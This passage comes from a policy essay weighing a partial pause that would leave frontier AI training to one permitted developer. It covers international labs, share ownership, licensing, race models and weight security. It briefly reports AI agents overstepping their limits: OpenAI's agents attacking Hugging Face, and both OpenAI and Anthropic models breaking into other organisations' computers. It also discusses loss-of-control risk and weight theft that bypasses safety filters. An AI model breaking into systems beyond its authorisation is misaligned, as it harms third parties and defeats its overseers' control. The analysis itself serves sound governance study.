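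CERN has no legal monopoly either. Fermilab, near Chicago, ran the world's most powerful collider for more than two decades, and the United States was building a much larger one until Congress cancelled it in 1993 because of the cost. CERN's Large Hadron Collider has no equal today because nobody else has paid for one. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN and ITER, the fusion reactor that 35 nations are building in France, as precedents for this kind of physical concentration. But cost can't protect an AI monopoly while several companies can afford to compete, so MAGIC would need a legal ban.

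ITER also shows how slowly an international project can move. Its members signed their agreement in 2006, and in 2024 its managers postponed the start of research operations to 2034. An exclusive AI body that moved at that pace would cause a very long pause in frontier training, even if its members didn't want one.

### International bodies without a monopoly

An international laboratory could give more countries a say in frontier AI without requiring other laboratories to close. Abecassis and colleagues propose one for what they call bridge powers, countries with substantial talent and resources but not enough to keep up with the frontier alone. They estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They argue that countries without frontier models will either fall behind or have to depend on foreign models, which the owners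 can restrict or withdraw.

Their partnership would pool computing power, researchers and specialised data. Most of the work would take place at a few core sites. Members could contribute money, chips or staff in return for licences. Governments would oversee the partnership, but its managers would be independent enough to make decisions without long searches for consensus. It would specialise in reliable models for uses such as government services, so it wouldn't have to match every American investment.

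An international body without the United States could plausibly gather enough chips, though with little margin. Known clusters in the other G7 countries had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100s in October 2025, about a quarter of what it would take to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 90 days. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, which would be enough if they were all finished on time and governments gave the project priority. But frontier training runs would be larger by then, and most of the chips would still come from American companies. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as potential recruits, although they include everyone who comes from outside the United States and China, many of whom presumably already have good jobs in California.

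This plan would work against a partial pause in the short run by adding another well-funded developer to the race, but it might help bring one about later. MacAskill imagines a group of democracies forming a coalition and then negotiating with the United States. He lists the threat of an independent programme among the things that could persuade the United States to negotiate, and a working bridge-power laboratory would make that threat credible.

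OpenAI's leaders want an international body that doesn't train AI itself. In May 2026 the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said it would support a governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In a Financial Times article that July, Sam Altman proposed a forum that would set standards, assess capabilities and risks, and give countries and companies that follow the rules access to the technology, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). This offer of access resembles the one MacAskill would make to countries in good standing, except that OpenAI would still be free to train.

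Governments have asked for something similar. In September 2026, 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa, called for mandatory testing and asked UN members to explore an institution for standards and verification. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories listed in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). In October, about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a body to set containment standards and keep a register of security incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026).

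None of these appeals calls for an international laboratory or a ban on private training. An exclusive body would still need much of the same inspection system, because it would have to detect training by anyone else. Governments that wanted MAGIC in ten years could reasonably start by setting up inspections.

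## What is the case for leaving frontier training to companies?

Many opponents of a partial pause want governments to set safety rules and keep dangerous models off the market. But they doubt that a ministry or an international body would train AI more safely than a well-regulated company, and they think excluding companies would have major downsides.

### Open Global Investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies develop AGI, that people and governments anywhere can buy their shares, and that the host country regulates them within familiar company and property law. His worked example is a single American company, AGI Corp:

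1. AGI Corp lists its shares on a stock exchange. Individuals, pension funds, charities and foreign governments buy them, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country.
2. Every share earns profits, but some carry far more votes than others (1, 10 or 1,000 in his illustration). Anyone can buy the one-vote shares. The government might reserve the others for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.
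3. The American government can block unsafe products, vet technical staff for spies, and halt work on stronger models until the company meets safety and security standards.
4. The government promises not to nationalise the company or tax it punitively. To make the promise credible, AGI Corp puts some data centres abroad. Foreign governments might also hold cryptographic keys that let a large majority of them, acting together, shut the data centres down.

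Bostrom also describes a version with several competing companies, which is close to the present situation. The single-company version could itself be a partial pause, because he suggests the government could outlaw unlicensed AGI projects and give AGI Corp the only licence. His model is mainly about who should own a developer, and he doesn't choose between the two versions.

He thinks the model is feasible because most of it already exists. An international laboratory needs a treaty and a lot of public money, while AGI Corp needs investors and a stock exchange. Property rights may also be harder to override than treaties. In the United States, Congress can override a treaty with a later law, but the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

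Wide ownership is also meant to protect the company. Powerful people who had invested in AGI Corp would lose money by seizing or sabotaging it, and rival countries could buy into the project instead of fighting it. But politicians who owned shares would have the same conflict of interest as a government that did, so wide ownership would discourage regulation as well as seizure.

Bostrom concedes that shareholdings would not persuade America's rivals to give up their own AGI projects today. He made a more modest claim to Gulan Media (2026), that cross-investment was one possible form of partial cooperation. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* points out that China also restricts foreign investment and keeps tight control of its companies. Bostrom replies that this makes his model less likely to happen but no less desirable, which is an awkward answer because the model's main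 attraction is its feasibility.

Bostrom also concedes that the United States would collect most of the tax on AGI Corp's profits, and that other countries might find an intergovernmental project more legitimate. He adds that if AI progress became very fast, new regulations would arrive too late, so officials might have to work inside the company or run it as a public-private partnership. AGI Corp would then look much like Aschenbrenner's government project. Bostrom intends the model only for the period before full superintelligence.

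### Is it fairer than a national project?

Bostrom points out that a project owned by the American government would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares this with worldwide share ownership using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. The American project would have a coefficient of about 0.96, even if all Americans shared it equally. He guesses that the coefficient for worldwide share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

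It would take little to close that gap. If the United States gave a fraction x of the benefits to foreigners, in equal amounts, the coefficient for its project would be

G = 0.958 − x

Giving away 4% to 6% would bring the American project into Bostrom's range for share ownership. He could reply that a government wouldn't have to share, and that taxes on AGI Corp and its shareholders would also spread its profits more widely.

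A single number also doesn't distinguish money from power. By Bostrom's figures, the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the country's publicly traded shares but have only 1% of the votes in an election. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* objects that corporate governance was not designed or tested for controlling political power. If AGI gave a company that kind of power, it would be held by the largest shareholders, or by a chief executive able to ignore them. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but thinks they would have even less under a purely American project or a privately held company.

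Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 is a partial test. Google's owner, Alphabet, and Meta were already listed, although *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026) calls Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, or about 5% of the company. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that it set aside up to a fifth of them for ordinary investors, who therefore bought at most about 1% of Anthropic in the offering. Many more people will own a little through index funds, which buy shares in every large listed company.

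These investors get a share of the profits but little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders get one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust of financially disinterested outsiders can choose most of the board. The founders own about 10% of the company. Each can sell or give away 98% of their stock before losing their say over the special share, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Bostrom's high-vote shares would allow something similar. There is a safety case for this, because founders who can't be outvoted can delay a model even if investors object. But then safety depends on the founders and the trust, and wide ownership contributes very little to it.

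*Open global investment comparisons and critique* summarises a different complaint from the cryptographer Wei Dai, who thinks the model rewards founders and early investors for making a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's founders held stakes worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price. Bostrom answers that it might be wrong to punish people retroactively for following the existing rules, but he would accept higher taxes on such fortunes if the taxes stopped well short of confiscation.

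### The argument from competition

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute describes markets as a process of discovery, in which companies try different methods and products and learn from the results which ones work. If the state owned the developers, officials would have to decide in advance which firms and technical solutions to support. Thierer would rather deal with AI's harms through broad taxes or general regulations.

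Customers of frontier companies can and do change suppliers, which they couldn't do under a monopoly. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2026, and its revenue grew by more than 140% in the second quarter. In the third quarter its growth slowed to about 47%, while OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50%, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi blames Anthropic's slowdown partly on models that people disliked and on an impressive rival from OpenAI. OpenAI's sales then stalled for two months after it released a disappointing model, GPT-6.2, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

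But competition rewards companies for what their customers notice and care about, so it protects everyone else much less. Buying from another AI company would not have protected Hugging Face from the attack by OpenAI's agents.

Companies also don't bear the full cost of a disaster, because their shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. Suppose that a six-month delay would cost Anthropic $34 billion, twice its revenue in the third quarter. Suppose also that a disaster would do $20 trillion of damage, including the loss of Anthropic's entire value of $2 trillion. The delay is worthwhile for shareholders only if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least

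34 ÷ 2,000 = 1.7 percentage points.

For society as a whole, 0.17 percentage points (34 ÷ 20,000) would be enough. The damage figure is invented, but greater damage would widen the gap. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller accidents, though no insurer could pay $20 trillion.

This is a strong argument for regulation, but a weaker one for excluding companies. A regulator could order the delay, and officials running a state laboratory wouldn't pay for a disaster out of their own pockets either.

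Anthropic says it will restrain itself. On the day of its listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make the company's systems safe and said it would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. However, thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless its AI helped to build later models.

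Market liberals also worry that state control outlasts the reason for it. Britain's Post Office took over nearly all the country's telephones in 1912 and kept its monopoly until the early 1980s, but the American government's monopoly on nuclear reactors lasted only eight years. A partial pause could have an expiry date, but by then the permitted developer would have staff and contractors with good reason to lobby for renewal.

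Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, makes a more limited case. He distinguishes frontier models from the chips and data centres they run on and from the applications companies build with them. He thinks the argument for state ownership is strongest for frontier models and weakest for applications. Even for frontier models, he expects that AI from nationalised laboratories might be safer but would very likely arrive later and be less capable. Supporters of a partial pause might happily accept slower progress and less capable AI in exchange for more safety.

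### What would a ban interrupt?

The two leading companies are already very large. The quarterly results below come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), the count of Anthropic's customers from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and the spending commitments from Mint and Hindustan Times.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | About $17 billion | $10 billion |
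| Operating loss in the same quarter | $567 million | $10.9 billion |
| Customers | Over 11,900 that spend at least $100,000 a year | About 100 million who pay for ChatGPT |
| Long-term spending commitments, mostly for computing | $901 billion | About $750 billion |
| Valuation in late 2026 | About $2 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently, so their revenue figures are only roughly comparable. OpenAI's paying customers are 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies about 1.2 billion weekly users. Anthropic's big customers include more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies.

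Most of this business could continue, because most proposals for a partial pause leave existing products alone. Companies could become more profitable for a while if they stopped paying for frontier training. OpenAI currently spends more than twice what it earns. But a strict limit on further training of existing models, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, could stop companies from updating their products or fixing faults that require retraining.

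The larger loss would be future models. Each company is valued at about 30 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, so investors expect enormous growth. Some of that growth could come from wider use of today's models, but much of it presumably depends on better ones. Private AI companies raised $226 billion in the first three months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to AUT's *What happens when AI giants go public?*. A ban on frontier training would make many of those investments worth far less, and the companies would still owe money under contracts for data centres they no longer needed. The state could take over some of those contracts for the permitted developer.

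OpenAI's sales stalled while its competitors were improving, so the stall might not mean that existing products would lose their value within months under a ban. If the ban applied to every competitor, today's models would lose value more slowly, unless the permitted developer sold something better.

Investors' losses also differ from society's. If better AI would lead to new medicines, any delay the ban causes would hurt patients, but they would lose much less if the permitted developer built similar models and let drug companies use them. Society's loss therefore depends on how much slower the permitted developer is and how widely it shares its models, and none of the financial figures measure either.

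### Licences for any company that qualifies

Licensing companies is a middle course between leaving them alone and excluding them. In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed to the US Senate a licensing agency that could withdraw the licence of any developer that broke the rules. Critics suspected him of wanting to keep out smaller rivals. Licensing would preserve competition and let a regulator order delays that companies wouldn't choose.

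How much competition survived would depend on the conditions.

| Condition for a licence | Who could meet it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits, incident reports and vetted staff | Most current frontier developers | Regulated competition |
| $50 billion in reserve to pay for damage | OpenAI, Anthropic and the technology giants | A closed group of rich companies |
| Model weights secure against the best foreign spies | Perhaps only a government site | In effect, a government monopoly |
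| Proof that the model will stay under human control | Nobody yet | In effect, a total pause |

The reserve requirement would shut out almost any start-up but not the leading companies. OpenAI had more than $130 billion at the end of September, and Anthropic had about as much even before its listing. The security condition could exclude every company if Aschenbrenner is right that private firms can't protect their weights from a determined state. A legislature could pass any of these rules without mentioning a partial pause.

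Nuclear power shows how licensing can nearly stop an industry from growing. In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved construction of new power reactors for the first time since 1978, although no federal law banned them in those years. Slower growth in electricity demand and rising costs explain much of the gap, but safety rules contributed to those costs.

A government that wanted to keep the field open could publish the licence conditions in advance and set a deadline for each licensing decision. It could also build a secure data centre and rent space to smaller companies, which would lower the cost of meeting the security requirements, the hardest condition. The licensed companies would still race one another, so a regulator worried about speed would need to limit how fast each could develop AI.

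## Do fewer developers mean less risk?

The simplest calculation favours having fewer developers. If each of n projects has a chance p of causing a disaster, and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If five projects each carry an independent 5% risk, the total risk is 22.6%. Closing four of them would cut it to 5% if the remaining project stayed as safe as before. That project could become riskier, because a partial pause could give the work to a less experienced institution or let one developer attempt larger training runs than any company could manage. Closing the other four would still be safer as long as the remaining project's risk stayed below 22.6%.

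National monopolies would leave at least two projects. Rendall and colleagues worry that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. They call it "global Russian roulette" when several powers do this. If the United States and China each accepted an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 19%.

Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because companies use similar designs and hire one another's staff. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Suppose part of each project's 5% risk comes from a flaw that all five share, which would cause a disaster in every project or in none.

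| Risk from the shared flaw | Total risk from five projects |
|---|---|
| None | 22.6% |
| 2.5% | 14.4% |
| 4% | 8.9% |
| 5% (the whole risk) | 5% |

Limiting development to a single developer reduces risk only if that developer's risk is below the figure in the second column. In the last row, closing four of the five projects does not reduce risk unless the remaining one becomes safer.

The formula also treats p as fixed. Advocates of a partial pause think competition raises p, in which case removing rivals would make the remaining developer more careful. Economists and philosophers have built models to test this.

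### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

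The payoffs are:

- 1 for the winner if its AI is safe
- 1 − e for every other team if the winner's AI is safe
- 0 for everyone if there is a disaster

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is ε/n, because the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway and its victory is now slightly more likely to end in disaster. The gain and cost balance when

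s = µ ÷ (en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. More teams or more enmity raises the risk. A higher µ lowers it, because skill then matters more to the result than cutting corners does.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With enmity at 0.5, the three formulas give these chances of disaster:

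| What each team knows | µ = 2, two teams | µ = 2, five teams | µ = 6, two teams | µ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 19% | 44% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% | 8.1% | 19% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk, but in the middle row at µ = 6, five teams are safer than two. At this level of enmity, that is true once µ exceeds about 3.8. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks that strong teams don't need to take, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge, and think dividing them would help only in very specific situations.

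In every case in the table, more knowledge raises the risk or leaves it unchanged. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that information can also lower the risk, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less.

The model's assumptions favour monopoly. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because precautions only slow it down and it would win anyway. A real developer might not know how to make its AI safe, however slowly it worked.

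### Newer models of the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, they spend more of it on speed, and the risk rises. If there are enough companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they do so because a company would suffer from a rival's disaster whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

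In the same model, having fewer developers doesn't always reduce risk. A government project that put safety first could make private companies more cautious, even though it would add a competitor. When there are only a few companies, giving them more resources can also improve safety, because they then have enough for both speed and precautions.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the effect of competition using illustrative numbers. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going faster improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research, and a disaster at any lab ruins all of them.

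| Who sets the pace | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five competing labs | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three competing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Two competing labs | 27.7 months | 53% |
| A common rule for all labs, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule for all labs, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When he starts from 25% instead, the unlimited common rule gives 3.8%. The model is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting a disaster.

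It also shows how much of the benefit comes from ending competition. Gan works out how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. Call this requirement h. For N competing labs,

h = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, which measures the labs' impatience, κ is how strongly an early finish improves a lab's chance of the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, h is 33 times as large as under the common rule. With one lab (N = 1), the second term disappears and h equals r, as it does under the common rule. So in this model a sole developer would be no safer than several labs under an enforceable speed limit, which wouldn't require any lab to close.

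Both depend on having enough time. To reach the 6% figure, the labs would have to cut capability research to 0.06% of their computing power and take more than four extra years. With only 12 months to spare, the risk is still 47%. A sole American developer with a Chinese competitor a year behind might be in roughly that position.

A company can't achieve much by slowing down alone. If only one of the three labs adopted the slow pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

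Researchers disagree about whether rivals could slow down without a regulator. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even an enormous potential disaster wouldn't deter them, because it would hurt a developer equally whether it moved first or waited. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result for two companies that can change speed at any time. When the risk is low, both race. At intermediate levels, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When the risk is high enough, endless racing is no longer a stable outcome, and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up.

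The results differ because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a leader that pauses makes the disaster less likely, so the disaster doesn't cancel out. Gan's labs choose one pace for the whole period, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to each other if they can see what their rivals are doing. If companies can hide new capabilities for a while, cheating becomes more attractive. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals was mostly harmful, but their teams choose their safety level only once and can't use that knowledge to enforce restraint.

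*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a short, simplified race and found that their choices depended on their position and on how their opponent behaved. But every version of the experiment included an opponent, so it can't show what would happen without one. The risks also fell only on the player who took them, whereas an AI disaster would hurt others too. And the main findings came from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance.

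### The unilateralist's curse

Having many developers could be dangerous even if none of them cared about winning. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each estimates the action's value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. A harmful action therefore happens if even one person mistakenly estimates that its value is positive.

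The formula is the same as for independent accidents, except that p is now the chance that one person wrongly approves. In their example, the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, so p is about 16%. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

For frontier AI, the action might be continuing a training run after an ambiguous warning. Appointing a sole developer would bring the chance of a wrong decision back to 16%. Bostrom and colleagues consider a similar rule, under which the tallest person decides for the group. This rule removes the group's bias towards acting but does not protect against that person's mistakes.

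They prefer other remedies, such as sharing evidence before deciding or following a law that requires a collective decision. Each person could also require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. In one version of the model, four people do best if they act only when their estimate exceeds 1 instead of 0. Governments could similarly require several independent assessors to approve an AI training run, whoever carries it out. The curse is therefore a better argument for joint decisions than for a single developer.

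It also works in reverse, because if any member of a group can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides. If each founding country's shutdown switch in MacAskill's international project worked without the others, one country's mistake could stop the project. Someone who thinks a mistaken halt does much less harm than a mistaken training run would probably accept that risk.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that even the researchers who proposed the principle concede that history doesn't clearly support it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that people who know they might be wrong can allow for it, so the curse doesn't affect everyone who is able to act alone. Both are reasonable objections to applying the curse everywhere. But AI companies also have money at stake, which could make them more optimistic than the well-meaning judges in the model,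 who are as likely to underestimate the value of acting as to overestimate it.

### One Western project or several?

The models mostly treat developers as interchangeable, but a national monopoly would face foreign rivals. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether the United States and its allies should combine their AGI projects. The answer depends partly on the size of the American lead over China, because a country that is far ahead can slow down later without being overtaken.

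Combining the companies' chips should speed up the Western project. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the pace of research, so a merger of four equal companies could move twice as fast as any one of them. But Hadshar and Davidson expect bureaucracy and a loss of innovation to reduce the gain. China might also merge its own projects, or try to slow the Western one by blockading Taiwan.

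Suppose that American companies are 18 months from AGI and Chinese companies are 27 months away. These invented numbers show how the lead could grow or shrink:

| What happens | United States reaches AGI | China reaches AGI | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody merges | 18 months | 27 months | 9 months |
| The US doubles its speed and China doesn't react | 9 months | 27 months | 18 months |
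| The US doubles its speed and China goes 50% faster | 9 months | 18 months | 9 months |
| The US goes only 20% faster and China goes 50% faster | 15 months | 18 months | 3 months |

In the third row, the lead is the same as before the merger, but AGI arrives nine months sooner, leaving less time for safety research beforehand. Theft could shorten any of these leads.

A longer lead helps only if the project uses it to be more careful. Hadshar and Davidson think this might be harder after a merger. If politicians had created the project to beat China, stopping at the crucial moment would seem to betray its purpose. A large lead could also make the other side more reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a country that is behind in a race for a risky technology. A very hostile and capable country may take the risk of using the technology before it has caught up, while one that is only moderately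 hostile, or not very capable, waits until it has.

Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that a merger would end competition at home, because teams inside one project can race each other. Separate companies have some reasons to be careful, because rivals can expose their failures, publishing safety research can make them look responsible, and customers can choose safer products if they can recognise them.

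Overall, they conclude that nobody should be confident either way. They tentatively guess that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one project. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and say that a higher estimate could change that judgement. They also mention that China might lack the chips to respond, in which case a merger would extend the American lead.

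Part of their case depends on governments regulating several companies well, and events since 2024 have not strengthened that part. Gan points out that the voluntary White House accord set no limit on speed. Audits could still persuade labs to do more safety work, but in Gan's model, if every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would also race faster, and the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

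Hadshar and Davidson think the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects. They suggest two compromises. A central project could do the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. Or several companies could continue training but would need a central body's approval before building anything significantly more capable. The first is a partial pause if only the central project is allowed to train, while the second is closer to licensing.

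### Independent checks and shared errors

The formula for independent accidents also applies to a benefit of having several developers. If each of five teams independently has a 20% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw in a common training method, the chance that at least one notices is 67%. A single team would have to be much better at finding flaws to match that. The other teams benefit only if the one that finds the flaw tells them, and a company might not do so if the information would help its competitors.

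This benefit is smaller when developers use similar methods, and so is the extra danger from having several of them. Teams that train the same kind of model on the same kind of data may all miss the same flaw, so two companies that use different safety methods are a better safeguard than five that copy one another.

An error could also spread further under a partial pause. If the permitted developer let companies build on its model, a mistake in it could end up in most advanced AI products. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) warns that one flaw could cause simultaneous failures if banks or hospitals relied on a small number of AI systems. With several suppliers, some customers might have a working alternative. On the other hand, a sole developer that found a fault could warn everyone and withdraw the model without having to persuade competitors to do the same.

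Similarity can affect companies' behaviour too. In Choi and colleagues' model, two companies decide whether to release an AI product now or test it first. A company gains most from releasing early when both products turn out to be safe, because it takes customers from a competitor whose product also works. The more alike the products are, the more often both are safe, so similarity makes companies more likely to rush to release without testing. When testing is unreliable, though, each company may wait for the other to release first and learn from what happens. The model assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm, so it fits an AI that gives bad medical advice better than one that has escaped control.

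A sole developer could keep some of this variety by funding separate teams with different approaches to safety and letting outside evaluators test their work. The network of fewer than ten laboratories that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest would keep more of it. Either arrangement would make development somewhat slower and less secret, and managers could still cancel the less fashionable approach, which they couldn't do if a rival company were pursuing it.

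### Has competition changed companies' commitments?

Anthropic provides the clearest recent evidence that competition can weaken a safety promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the 2023 first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer quotes the old wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

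On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the promise. Firstpost reports that, in a statement to Business Insider, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which is still in the July version.

The revision also introduced public risk reports, with provision for external review. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the risks the company takes but have less assurance that it will stop taking them.

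The company's explanation is credible because it matches what the race models predict. It is also convenient, since a company can always blame its rivals for abandoning a costly promise. Competition did not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from suspending some of their training in the summer of 2026, although those pauses were short and followed embarrassing incidents. The promise Anthropic abandoned could have required it to stop for as long as its safeguards were inadequate, which might have cost it far more.

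Competition didn't stop good practices from spreading either. GovAI credits company frameworks like Anthropic's with helping shape California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, so a voluntary policy can lead to legal duties for a company's rivals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence about how well these work in the long run.

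Anthropic's complaint about regulation matters as much as its complaint about competition. A binding rule for every American company might have let Anthropic keep its original promise without losing ground to American rivals, and without closing any of them. Chinese competition would have remained, as it would under an American monopoly.

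## Could the permitted developer keep its models secure?

A partial pause works only while the excluded developers lack the permitted developer's weights. A foreign intelligence agency that copied a sole permitted developer's weights would end the monopoly and hold the only other copy of the strongest model in the world, whereas copying one American company's weights in 2026 would have given it a model about as good as several others on the market. Every large intelligence service would therefore make the permitted developer its first target.

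Stolen weights are cheap to use. RAND (2024), an American research institute, cites a cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, and less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens with a finished model. A thief would also escape many safeguards, because developers often run them as separate programs that block dangerous requests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's disclosures, Anthropic's public Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5 but broader filters, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

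The damage from a theft also depends on what the permitted developer does next. If it keeps training, the stolen model soon falls behind. If it waits for proof of safety, as MAGIC would, the stolen model stays at the frontier and the thief can continue training it, so a more cautious developer needs more security.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and sending soldiers to seize the building. It defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each should usually stop. Each level includes the requirements of the ones below it.

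| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A record of who has used sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff computers |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
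| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed about the last two. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the best state hackers. Some also thought that no more than a few dozen people could safely have access to the weights, but others considered that limit unnecessary or impossible.

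A sole permitted developer would need SL5, which RAND considered unattainable in 2024. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that builders could construct SL5 sites with proven technology, using one-way data links. However, these sites would run finished models rather than train new ones, and would have limited connections, fixed software and very few visitors. Researchers who train models change their software constantly, so this approach helps least with training, the one activity that a partial pause reserves for the permitted developer.

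Others are working to close the remaining gap. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is a first attempt to write detailed requirements for AI data centres. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a national sprint towards SL5.

How secure a model can be also depends on how many people use it. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets 1 megabyte leave the building each second. A thief who used the whole connection would need

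(2 × 10^12) ÷ 10^6 = 2 million seconds,

or about 23 days. With a limit of 10 kilobytes a second, the theft would take over six years. That is still enough for about 50 researchers to receive answers at once, but hopeless for a public chatbot. Thieves could compress the weights, so the real margin would be smaller. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits too: some found them extremely useful, and others thought they would fail to stop thieves while badly hampering legitimate users.

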